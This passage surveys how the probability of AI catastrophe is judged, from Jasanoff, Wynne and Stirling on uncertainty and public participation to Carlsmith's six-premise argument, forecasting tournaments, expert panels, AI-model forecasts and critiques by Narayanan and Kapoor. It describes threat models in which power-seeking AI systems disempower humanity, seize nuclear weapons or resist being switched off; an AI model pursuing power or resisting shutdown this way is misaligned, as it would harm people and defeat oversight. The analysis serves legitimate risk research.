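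Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, adds that carefully designed events to which officials invite the public can close a debate as firmly as a narrow risk assessment, especially when the organisers want a consensus. He would have participants map the alternatives and the political implications of each, with the decision then made through open politics. This avoids a false consensus, but participation then produces no decision.

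The public sometimes takes part without being invited. In 1998 a small American cotton-seed company, Delta and Pine Land, patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, so farmers could not save seed for the next year. The product was still years from the market when rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company. A campaign group called RAFI named the technique "Terminator" after the film, won allies such as the Rockefeller Foundation, and forced Monsanto to back down. Jasanoff reads the episode as the public assessing a technology that official bodies had failed to assess.

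The campaign is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants a say over AI systems that do not exist yet, because the campaigners won before anyone had sold the seeds. But they had to persuade only one company, whereas several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI. The campaign also shows that a good name and strong allies can stop a product, but it does not show that the product deserved to be stopped.

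Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018), in *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, worked through an idealised risk assessment of synthetic biology to see where the public can usefully take part. At the start, people have to agree that a problem exists, choose which solutions to compare and say what they want to protect. Public involvement is essential here and fairly easy to arrange. When a company proposed to release genetically engineered mosquitoes in the Florida Keys without winning over the residents, it met immediate opposition. Involving the public in calculating probabilities is much harder, because the work takes specialist training. Experts use formal methods to turn their beliefs into numbers, and Stirling and colleagues knew of nobody who had used such methods with the affected public. Later, citizens can help with monitoring and with checking predictions against what happened.

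This division of labour fits Jasanoff's idea of complementing prediction. The public helps decide what to estimate, specialists produce the numbers, and both find out whether the estimates were right. For an AI catastrophe the last step is missing, so more depends on the first two.

### Jasanoff on AI

Jasanoff discussed AI on a podcast that accompanied Harvard Gazette's *Is AI friend or foe?* (2024). After decades of studying risk, she was struck that people kept linking AI to extinction but seldom said how it would come about. She asked whether they imagined AI systems taking over nuclear arsenals or displacing the human capacity to think. It troubled her that people described the promises of AI much more specifically than the threat.

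Jasanoff added that societies chronically fail to invest in monitoring new technologies, because "brakes are not as exciting as accelerators". She also doubted that ethics would restrain a technology if engineers added it only at the end. Years earlier, in a discussion of nanotechnology, a sceptic had asked whether anybody knew of a case in which bioethicists had told researchers to stop, and nobody answered. Jasanoff would begin by asking what a good society looks like and whether the technology helps to achieve it. The computer scientist Martin Wattenberg, another guest, replied that a safe driver needs a clear view of the road, a speedometer and an airbag as well as brakes. His research tries to provide something similar by studying what happens inside neural networks.

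Her request for specific pathways was fair in 2024 and is useful now, because a warning without a pathway gives people nothing to monitor. But it is in tension with her 2003 paper, in which she criticised predictive methods for neglecting whatever analysts cannot specify. If a danger deserves attention only once somebody has described how it could happen, people will again neglect the dangers nobody has imagined. The most charitable reading is that she wanted people to imagine the dangers as vividly as the benefits, and did not mean that vague dangers are unreal.

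### Wynne's categories

Wynne quotes an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of a British commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the government's advisory committee on genetically modified organisms whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair asked which unknowns. The questioner replied that nobody can list them in advance, and that people have only their experience with other technologies to go on. The questioner then asked whether the committee should warn ministers that there might be dangers it could not address. The chair refused, saying that scientists have to be specific and cannot act on imaginings "from some fevered brow".

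The chair had a point, because a warning that applies equally to every new product doesn't help a minister judge any particular one. Wynne answers that nobody can measure ignorance, but people can say when there is likely to be more of it. For example, the faster a company turns immature science into a product, the more surprises it should expect. By that test, AI warrants a stronger warning than a new variety of wheat.

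Wynne had sorted the kinds of not knowing in *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992). Three of his categories are risk, uncertainty and ignorance, in much the same senses as before. The fourth, indeterminacy, covers cases in which a finding depends on conditions that nobody controls and that people later forget. Suppose a laboratory finds a pesticide safe for workers who wear gloves and spray on calm days. Its safety on farms depends on what farmers do, and more laboratory work cannot settle that because the farmers have not decided yet. The danger of a planned AI system likewise depends partly on who buys it, what they connect it to and how closely they watch it, so an engineer could understand the system perfectly and still not know how dangerous it will be.

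Research therefore cannot resolve indeterminacy the way it could fill a gap in knowledge, but governments can make rules about the conditions. Wynne complains that officials usually treat all these categories as "risk" and promise that more research will bring control.

He recommends coping with ignorance by slowing down, asking whose needs an innovation would meet, and comparing it with other ways of meeting them. He also wants society to support a variety of innovations, so that alternatives exist if one turns out to be harmful. Stirling agrees, citing the QWERTY keyboard and light-water nuclear reactors as choices that crowded out their rivals and became hard to reverse.

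Variety is good insurance against a product that disappoints, but it can backfire when a single failure is fatal. If one design for a powerful AI system had a 1% chance of killing everyone, then building five independent designs, each with that chance, would raise the total to

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

The advice makes sense for AI only if the alternatives include safer ways to reach the same goal, such as narrow medical software in place of a general system that can also do medicine.

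### Stirling's matrix and three AI dangers

Stirling sorts the kinds of not knowing into four categories, according to how confident people are about the probabilities and how confident they are about the outcomes themselves.

| | Confident about the outcomes | Not confident about the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident about the probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Not confident about the probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

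The new term, ambiguity, means that people disagree about what an outcome is or whether it counts as harm, and they may still disagree after the event. Everyone may be certain that farmers will plant a modified crop but disagree about whether the harm to look for is illness, the loss of local foods or a company's control over seed. Wynne had added a similar category to his own list by 2019.

Stirling recommends calculation for risk. Under uncertainty, he would let calculation inform a decision but not drive it, for example by testing how much the answer changes when the assumptions change. For ambiguity, he recommends discussion among people with different values, and for ignorance, attention to early warnings and alternative paths. He stresses that which category a person puts a danger in is subjective, because it reflects how that person regards the available knowledge.

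Payment fraud in which criminals use AI to imitate a manager's voice belongs in the risk cell, or soon will. The outcome is clear, since money leaves an account, and the fraud will happen often enough for insurers to count cases. But criminals change their methods whenever banks improve their defences, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's. An insurer who takes this objection seriously would move the fraud towards uncertainty.

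An AI system that gained control of nuclear weapons, the first pathway Jasanoff named, belongs under uncertainty because people can define the outcome exactly but have no past cases to count. Many statisticians would dispute this placement. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, hold that a person can always form one, and that using it is the only coherent way to compare options. They therefore see the uncertainty cell as risk with weaker evidence. Stirling accepts that people can assign such numbers, but objects that different people will reasonably assign different ones, and that no calculation can turn these into a single objective value.

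*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* takes a position in between. An assessor may be unable to put a number on a well-defined question, but the limit applies to that assessor with the evidence available at the time, and someone else might be able to quantify it later. This seems right, and it makes "unquantifiable" a weaker word than it sounds. Others would instead classify the danger as ignorance, because nobody can list all the routes by which a system might get control of the weapons.

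The loss of people's capacity to think for themselves, Jasanoff's other pathway, is the clearest case of ambiguity. If people stop writing their own letters because a machine does it better, some will call that decline and others progress, just as people disagree about calculators replacing mental arithmetic. In *Bringing back friction* (2025), the sociologist Helga Nowotny, whose earlier work Jasanoff drew on, considers dangers of this kind more pressing than the existential risks that big technology companies warn about. She sees the real challenge today as AI that replaces people instead of helping them. Researchers could move the danger into another cell by agreeing on a measure, such as how well adults reason without assistance, but they would first have to agree that it captures what they are afraid of losing.

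The ignorance cell has no example because naming a specific danger takes it at least partly out of the cell. People can only identify areas where surprises are likely. Dangers also move between cells over time. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness* finds that people may treat a disease as a manageable risk at one time and face only ignorance about it at another, even if nobody admits it. Within days, an outbreak can discredit a plan that people were confident in a year earlier.

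If placement in the matrix is subjective, an interested party can choose the cell that suits it. A company could call a danger "ignorance" to argue that there is nothing definite to regulate, while a campaigner could use the same word to demand a ban. The matrix can't prevent this, but it makes the choice visible. An opponent can then ask what evidence supports it, which is harder when everyone calls everything "risk".

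### Ranking, stopping and choosing whom to ask

Jasanoff's paper offers little help to an official who must choose only one danger to work on this year. She could use its four headings to describe voice fraud, nuclear takeover and the loss of independent thought in detail, but not to rank them.

Stirling replies that no other method can guarantee a uniquely correct order either. He appeals to Nobel-winning work in rational choice theory, evidently Kenneth Arrow's proof that no way of combining several people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few modest conditions at once. In a simple example, Ana ranks nuclear takeover first, then loss of thought, then fraud. Ben ranks loss of thought first, then fraud, then nuclear takeover. Carla ranks fraud first, then nuclear takeover, then loss of thought. Two of the three put nuclear takeover above loss of thought, two put loss of thought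 above fraud, and two put fraud above nuclear takeover, so majority voting gives no consistent order.

The reply only partly succeeds. Arrow's result concerns groups, so one official with settled values can still rank the dangers, and the result applies to a citizens' panel as much as to a panel of experts. Jasanoff's own position offers a better answer, because she never asked anyone to give up numbers. Citizens and experts can draw up the list and decide what counts as harm, and the official can then rank the items with rough estimates, though this approach relies on estimates where they are weakest.

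The method also gives no rule for when to stop deliberating. There is always another group to consult or assumption to examine, and a company that wants to avoid regulation could prolong the discussion for years. Jasanoff begins to answer this problem in a later work, *A New Climate for Society* (2010), where she describes "civic epistemologies", the settled habits by which a nation decides whose knowledge counts and when it knows enough to act. For example, American regulators rely heavily on mathematical models, while British regulators were long reluctant to judge risks to human health from animal tests. On this account, courts, parliaments and regulators decide when to stop, and deliberation informs their decisions.

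This works well enough within one country. But the same habits led France to embrace nuclear power and Germany to reject it, and the response to a danger that crosses borders cannot wait for each nation to reach its own conclusion. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, Jasanoff also says it is "never too late" to think carefully about where technology is going. That is sensible encouragement for most technologies, but it is false of any mistake that cannot be undone. A government that adopts her method for advanced AI would therefore have to add a deadline, or a rule against building until the discussion ends.

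Somebody also has to decide who takes part. In the same interview, Jasanoff suggested that a close community of physicists can settle the existence of a new particle among themselves, while the treatment of infectious disease calls for wider involvement. She gave seven questions to help strike the balance:

1. Who posed the questions for the experts?
2. Who claims to have expert knowledge?
3. On what authority do they claim it?
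4. What evidence do they use?
5. Who oversees or criticises them?
6. What chance do opponents have to express their views?
7. How do the parties settle disagreements?

Jasanoff's questions are better at exposing a bad selection than at producing a good one, since someone still has to answer them. The best defence of them is that leaving the matter to experts is also a selection, though usually an unnoticed one. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the history of nuclear weapons, 1970s biotechnology and polygraph testing to argue that experts who police themselves never do enough to earn the public's trust. If a company picks its own safety advisers, outsiders can at least use her list to ask who chose them and what would happen if they objected.

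Her list is harder to use for a danger that would affect everyone. No panel can include all eight billion people alive, or anyone not yet born. An organiser can draw participants by lot or invite people from countries without an AI industry, but each choice will favour some views over others. Anyone who collects estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe also has to choose whom to ask.

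## How a probability of AI catastrophe is produced

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe depends on who is asked, what counts as a catastrophe, the date by which it would have to happen, what forecasters are told to assume about the world, and how their answers are combined into one number. Researchers call a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people or AI models an elicitation. Every procedure in use turns judgements into numbers, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The details of the procedure can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

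### Multiplying premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to catastrophe into six steps and put a number on each. Joseph Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, and wanted to know how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity permanently by 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

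1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
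4. Some of the systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number but didn't calculate them with a formula. His doubt about step 2 came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised tools would do the work without any system that plans. He gave step 3 only 40% partly because developers would have decades to learn and would probably catch many problems in testing. At step 4 he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, but feared that the least careful developers would continue anyway and lead others to do the same. He admitted that he hadn't thought much about step 6.

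It is easy to get the conditions on these probabilities wrong. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a path floods on 40% of rainy days but never on dry ones. The chance of a flood on any given day is 50% × 40%, or 20%. Multiplying 50% by the overall flood rate of 20% would count the chance of rain twice and give 10%. Similarly, anyone estimating step 5 has to assume that AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, and then ask what would happen next.

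Small changes to the probabilities of the steps can change the product a lot. Someone who finds Carlsmith slightly too optimistic and adds ten percentage points to each of the first five steps gets 12%, while someone who subtracts ten points from each gets 1.8%. These results differ almost sevenfold, though neither person differs from Carlsmith by more than ten points on any step. The same change matters more when a step's probability is low. Raising step 3 from 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while lowering step 6 from 95% to 85% reduces it by only about a tenth. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

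In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave only the new total. Even if steps 1 and 2 were certain, his original probabilities for the other four would multiply to only 9.9%. He must therefore have become more worried about at least one later step, or about routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

A long list of steps can also bias the answer downwards. People hesitate to call anything 99% certain, so every extra step tends to shrink the product, and ten steps at 90% each give 35%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by rewriting the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He didn't think this helped much, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. The product also leaves out catastrophes in which one of the steps fails, for example because somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity rather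 than for profit. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

### Panels of forecasters

Another way to get a number is to ask many people and take the middle answer. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The others were experts, about 30 of whom answered as specialists in AI. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, forecasters first made their own estimates, then argued about them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The institute then reported the median, or middle answer, for each group.

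The organisers wanted to reward accuracy but could not wait until 2100 to award prizes. For dates after 2030, they therefore asked each forecaster to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and gave higher scores to those who came closest. This encourages people to consider arguments that others might find convincing, but it also rewards them for predicting the group's opinion, which could be wrong.

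The forecasters estimated the probability of two events by 2100. In the first, AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In the second, which the organisers counted as extinction, AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave the first event 2.13% and the second 0.38%, while the median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Within the same groups and for the same date, the median estimates were four to six times lower for extinction.

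The teams' written reasons help explain the drop. Several argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult, and one pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. An AI system trying to avoid being switched off would gain little by hunting them down.

The date in the question affected estimates more than the event did. The median AI expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity at 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. Estimates also rose when the organisers, in a survey after the tournament, told people to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's rose from 2% to 6%. Part of the increase may come from the wording, because the later question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to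 cause it.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that it repeats over three years, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. When the panel began in November 2025, the institute announced that it had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The ninth wave of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used the same threshold for a global catastrophe as the tournament. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

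These estimates average over very different futures, so the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about two of them separately. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answer for 2050 as 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For 2030 the answers are 0.08% and 1%, a proportionally wider gap. Forecasters on both sides of the argument thought fast progress adds danger because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt.

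A rough calculation shows how the overall estimate depends on the pace of progress. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, and *w* were the chance of the rapid one, then the overall 2% for 2050 would satisfy

2 = w × 5 + (1 − w) × 1,

which makes *w* one in four. The real panel need not have believed exactly this, since progress could fall between the two scenarios and medians do not combine as neatly as averages. But someone who accepts both conditional answers and is sure that progress will be rapid should say 5%, not 2%, without having learned anything new about how dangerous AI is.

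The word "caused" is also open to interpretation. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's total risk of a global catastrophe to AI. Some experts gave AI a larger share because they thought it was becoming so entangled with everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated war or disease as large dangers in their own right. If a general started a nuclear war after a faulty warning from an AI system, the two groups might well disagree about whether AI caused the catastrophe.

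The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert's estimate was 62%, about 30 times the estimate for a global catastrophe by the same date. A journalist could call either event an AI disaster, and so could use the same survey to report that experts think an AI disaster is likely or that they think it is very unlikely.

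### A panel that counted money as well as deaths

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 dangers from AI, including cyberattacks, false information and unemployment. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the dangers they knew about, so the number of raters per danger ranged from 34 to 163.

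For each danger, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" gave it a 15% chance. The researchers then averaged the answers.

Catastrophic harm meant any of the following: more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" as one example of intangible harm. A million deaths is less than a hundredth of the toll that counts as a global catastrophe in the tournament and the 2026 panel, and the financial threshold is lower still. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, a figure Carlsmith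 cites, so an AI failure that expensive would qualify even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a pilot test showed that some dangers already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that the kinds of harm may not be equally bad, since a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

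The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm in two futures. If governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI, the average estimates were 21.5% for harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21% for harm from people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. If governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures, both averages fell to 12%. The researchers described those measures only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies.

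Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened its account of the study with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions". It gave the full definition, which includes the $100 billion loss, further down. Someone who read only the opening would have thought the 21.5% was mainly about deaths.

It is also tempting to combine the dangers. In the future without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

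1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The dangers are not independent. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a careless race between companies could make many of the dangers worse at once. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs, and they warn against inferring that this chance is high.

The study reports a mean, which makes its result even harder to compare with those of the other panels. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1%, but the single 50% answer raises the mean to about 11%. The study also gives a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around its mean of 21.5%. That range describes how far the mean might move with a different sample of similar experts, not where the true chance of catastrophe probably lies.

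### Asking AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), which replaces the panel of people with four AI models. The institute picks them by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale, and allows only one model per family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web on its own, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The models repeat this every week, and the headline number is the median of their four answers.

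On 10 September the models' combined estimate of the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If 6% was the median, the middle two estimates averaged 6%, and because neither exceeded 7.5%, both must have been at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore gave fairly similar estimates, while Opus 5's was much lower. The mean of all four would have been 5.25%. Harford's figure of less than 5%, which seems to come from the same project, may reflect a different week.

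The models' estimates imply that most of the danger will come later. A 6% chance by 2050 is equivalent to about 0.25% a year, which is 25 times their estimate for the next 12 months. The estimates are also higher if AI improves faster. Each model forecast the best score on the capabilities index for March 2027. Assuming a score at the high end of each model's own forecast raised the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

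Automation makes it easy to ask hundreds of questions and to repeat them when the news changes. But estimates from four models made by two companies are less independent than estimates from four unrelated people, and a model that searches the web for evidence about AI catastrophe will probably find other people's estimates of it. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the models gave higher probabilities than its experts, who had answered a similar question three months earlier with 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100.

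### One person's judgement

Many of the best-known estimates come from individuals who weighed whatever seemed relevant and stated a number. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong goals would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century. Hadshar lists this beside Ord's other estimates, which include one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in six for all causes together. By Ord's estimates, AI therefore accounts for more than half of the total risk.

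Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", but deliberately doesn't specify how to measure that potential. Carlsmith, who borrowed the definition, noticed that under one obvious measure, the expected value of the future, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe. Few people would be confused by this in practice, but the choice of measure matters in harder cases, such as a world in which humans live comfortably under the control of machines.

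On stage in Washington in September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei said he really hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He didn't specify a date or an event. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, so he was probably speaking loosely. If he meant them exactly, the 25% would include every outcome short of a very good one.

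The Forecasting Research Institute has since described Amodei's estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, linking to the Axios article as its source. Amodei may believe that, but he didn't say it in the remarks that Axios reported.

### Comparing like with like

The table compares the main estimates. "A tenth die" means that AI causes the deaths of about 10% of humanity or more. For some estimates, the deaths had to occur within five years.

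| Source | Event | By when | Probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% | Product of six premises |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | A tenth die | 2050; 2100 | 0.73%; 2.13% | Median after team discussion |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | A tenth die | 2050; 2100 | 5%; 12% | Median after team discussion |
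| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | Median after team discussion |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | Median after team discussion |
| 2026 expert panel | A tenth die | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% | Median of a survey |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or civilisational harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5%, or 12% with safeguards | Mean after three rounds |
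| AIRO | A tenth die | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% | Median of four AI models |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals | 2120 | 10% | Individual judgement |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Individual judgement |

The institute introduced AIRO by contrasting Amodei's 25% with its panel's 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Much of the gap arises because Amodei's figure is for a vague event with no deadline, while the panel's figures are for a precisely defined event by a fixed date. An expert could consistently accept all three numbers by believing that a bad future is fairly likely but will probably arrive after 2050 and need not involve 800 million deaths.

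The Delphi study's estimate for 2030 was 21.5%, about 70 times the 2026 panel's 0.3%. The Delphi study defined the event so that a very expensive software failure could cause it, and its experts had to assume that nobody would introduce new safeguards. The way the experts were selected and the use of means may also have raised the estimate, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

Estimates that share a number can also hide a disagreement. Ord and Evan Hubinger both gave a figure of around 10%, but Ord was considering a century and Hubinger a decade. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is *h* and stays constant, the chance over *n* years is

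p = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If the yearly chance of catastrophe, *h*, is constant, Ord's 10% over 100 years puts it at about 0.1%. Hubinger's 10% over ten years puts it at about 1%, which is ten times as high. Hubinger was also estimating a narrower event than Ord, the death of every human. The yearly chance is unlikely to stay constant in reality, but the comparison shows that it is misleading to say the two men agree.

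Even careful tables can place estimates of different events side by side as if they were comparable. Hadshar lists the tournament's estimates of AI killing a tenth of humanity beside a figure of about 14% from Carlsmith. Carlsmith's figure, the product of his first four steps, is his probability that AI systems seeking power cause more than $1 trillion of damage. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and the pandemic killed far fewer than one person in ten. His 14% is therefore little help in judging whether he was more worried about mass death than the forecasters were.

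Some disagreement remains after all these corrections. Four groups put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, 5%, 12% and 12.3%. Their definitions are too similar to explain a nearly sixfold gap. In 2022, superforecasters and AI experts differed by almost as much, even though they answered the same question in the same months and read each other's arguments. The AI experts' 12% in 2022 came from about 30 AI specialists, while the panel's 5% in 2026 came from a much broader group that includes economists, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The institute would have to ask the same people the same question again to learn whether opinion has changed.

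## How far such probabilities can be trusted

Four estimates of the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity by 2100 run from about 2% to about 12%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not trust such numbers enough to act on them. They object to governments using the forecasts to restrict people's freedom, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, but not to forecasting human extinction as an academic exercise. A government that imposes burdens on people owes them a reason, and if the reason is a forecast, the forecaster has to be able to explain it.

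### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases (induction), a theory (deduction) or an appeal to personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI.

Induction needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate for a new one. A car insurer can use drivers in the same city, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these involved a machine more capable than humans, and most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build one and keep control of it.

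Even a large set of past cases may not make an estimate reliable. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of attacks falls along a regular curve as the number of deaths per attack rises. Extending the curve to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of about 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the curve fits attacks across three powers of ten and would have to hold for another seven. A slight bend in the curve could make the figure a thousand times smaller. AI has killed too few people for anyone to draw even the first part of such a curve.

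Scientists can deduce the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact even though nobody has seen one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid work, and it doesn't help them predict whether people would stay in control.

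That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

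An estimate can depend more on how the question is worded than on what the forecaster knows. titotal quotes a survey by the tournament's organisers in which 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction by AI before 2100. In a follow-up, the organisers first gave people examples of rare events, such as the one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median answer was one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. Either format could be responsible for the gap, since few people asked for a percentage would think of writing 0.000003%. Specialists might give steadier answers than the public, but the survey didn't test this.

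### Why a good record may not help

We often trust people's judgement, even when they can't explain it, if they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this doesn't work for forecasts of extinction, partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and partly because the usual ways of scoring forecasts can't detect overestimates of the probability of rare events.

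A forecaster can greatly overstate the chance of a rare disaster with little effect on their Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error. The score squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of one in a million and a forecaster says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. If the disaster doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001. Someone who says 50% about a coin toss gets a penalty of 0.25, so the exaggeration is hard to notice among the errors on everyday questions.

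Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. Reliably telling them apart would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has good reason to err on the high side.

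They also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting. In a footnote they accept that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the danger too. They find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out, because they think people who want to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for making laws, but examining only the reasons why estimates might be too high can't show that they are too high on balance.

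### Doing without the number

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from other dangers only in degree. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning. People who manage risks routinely work with rough, disputed expert estimates, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the difference is one of degree, but it is a large one, since the shuttle engineers had at least examined damaged seals from earlier flights.

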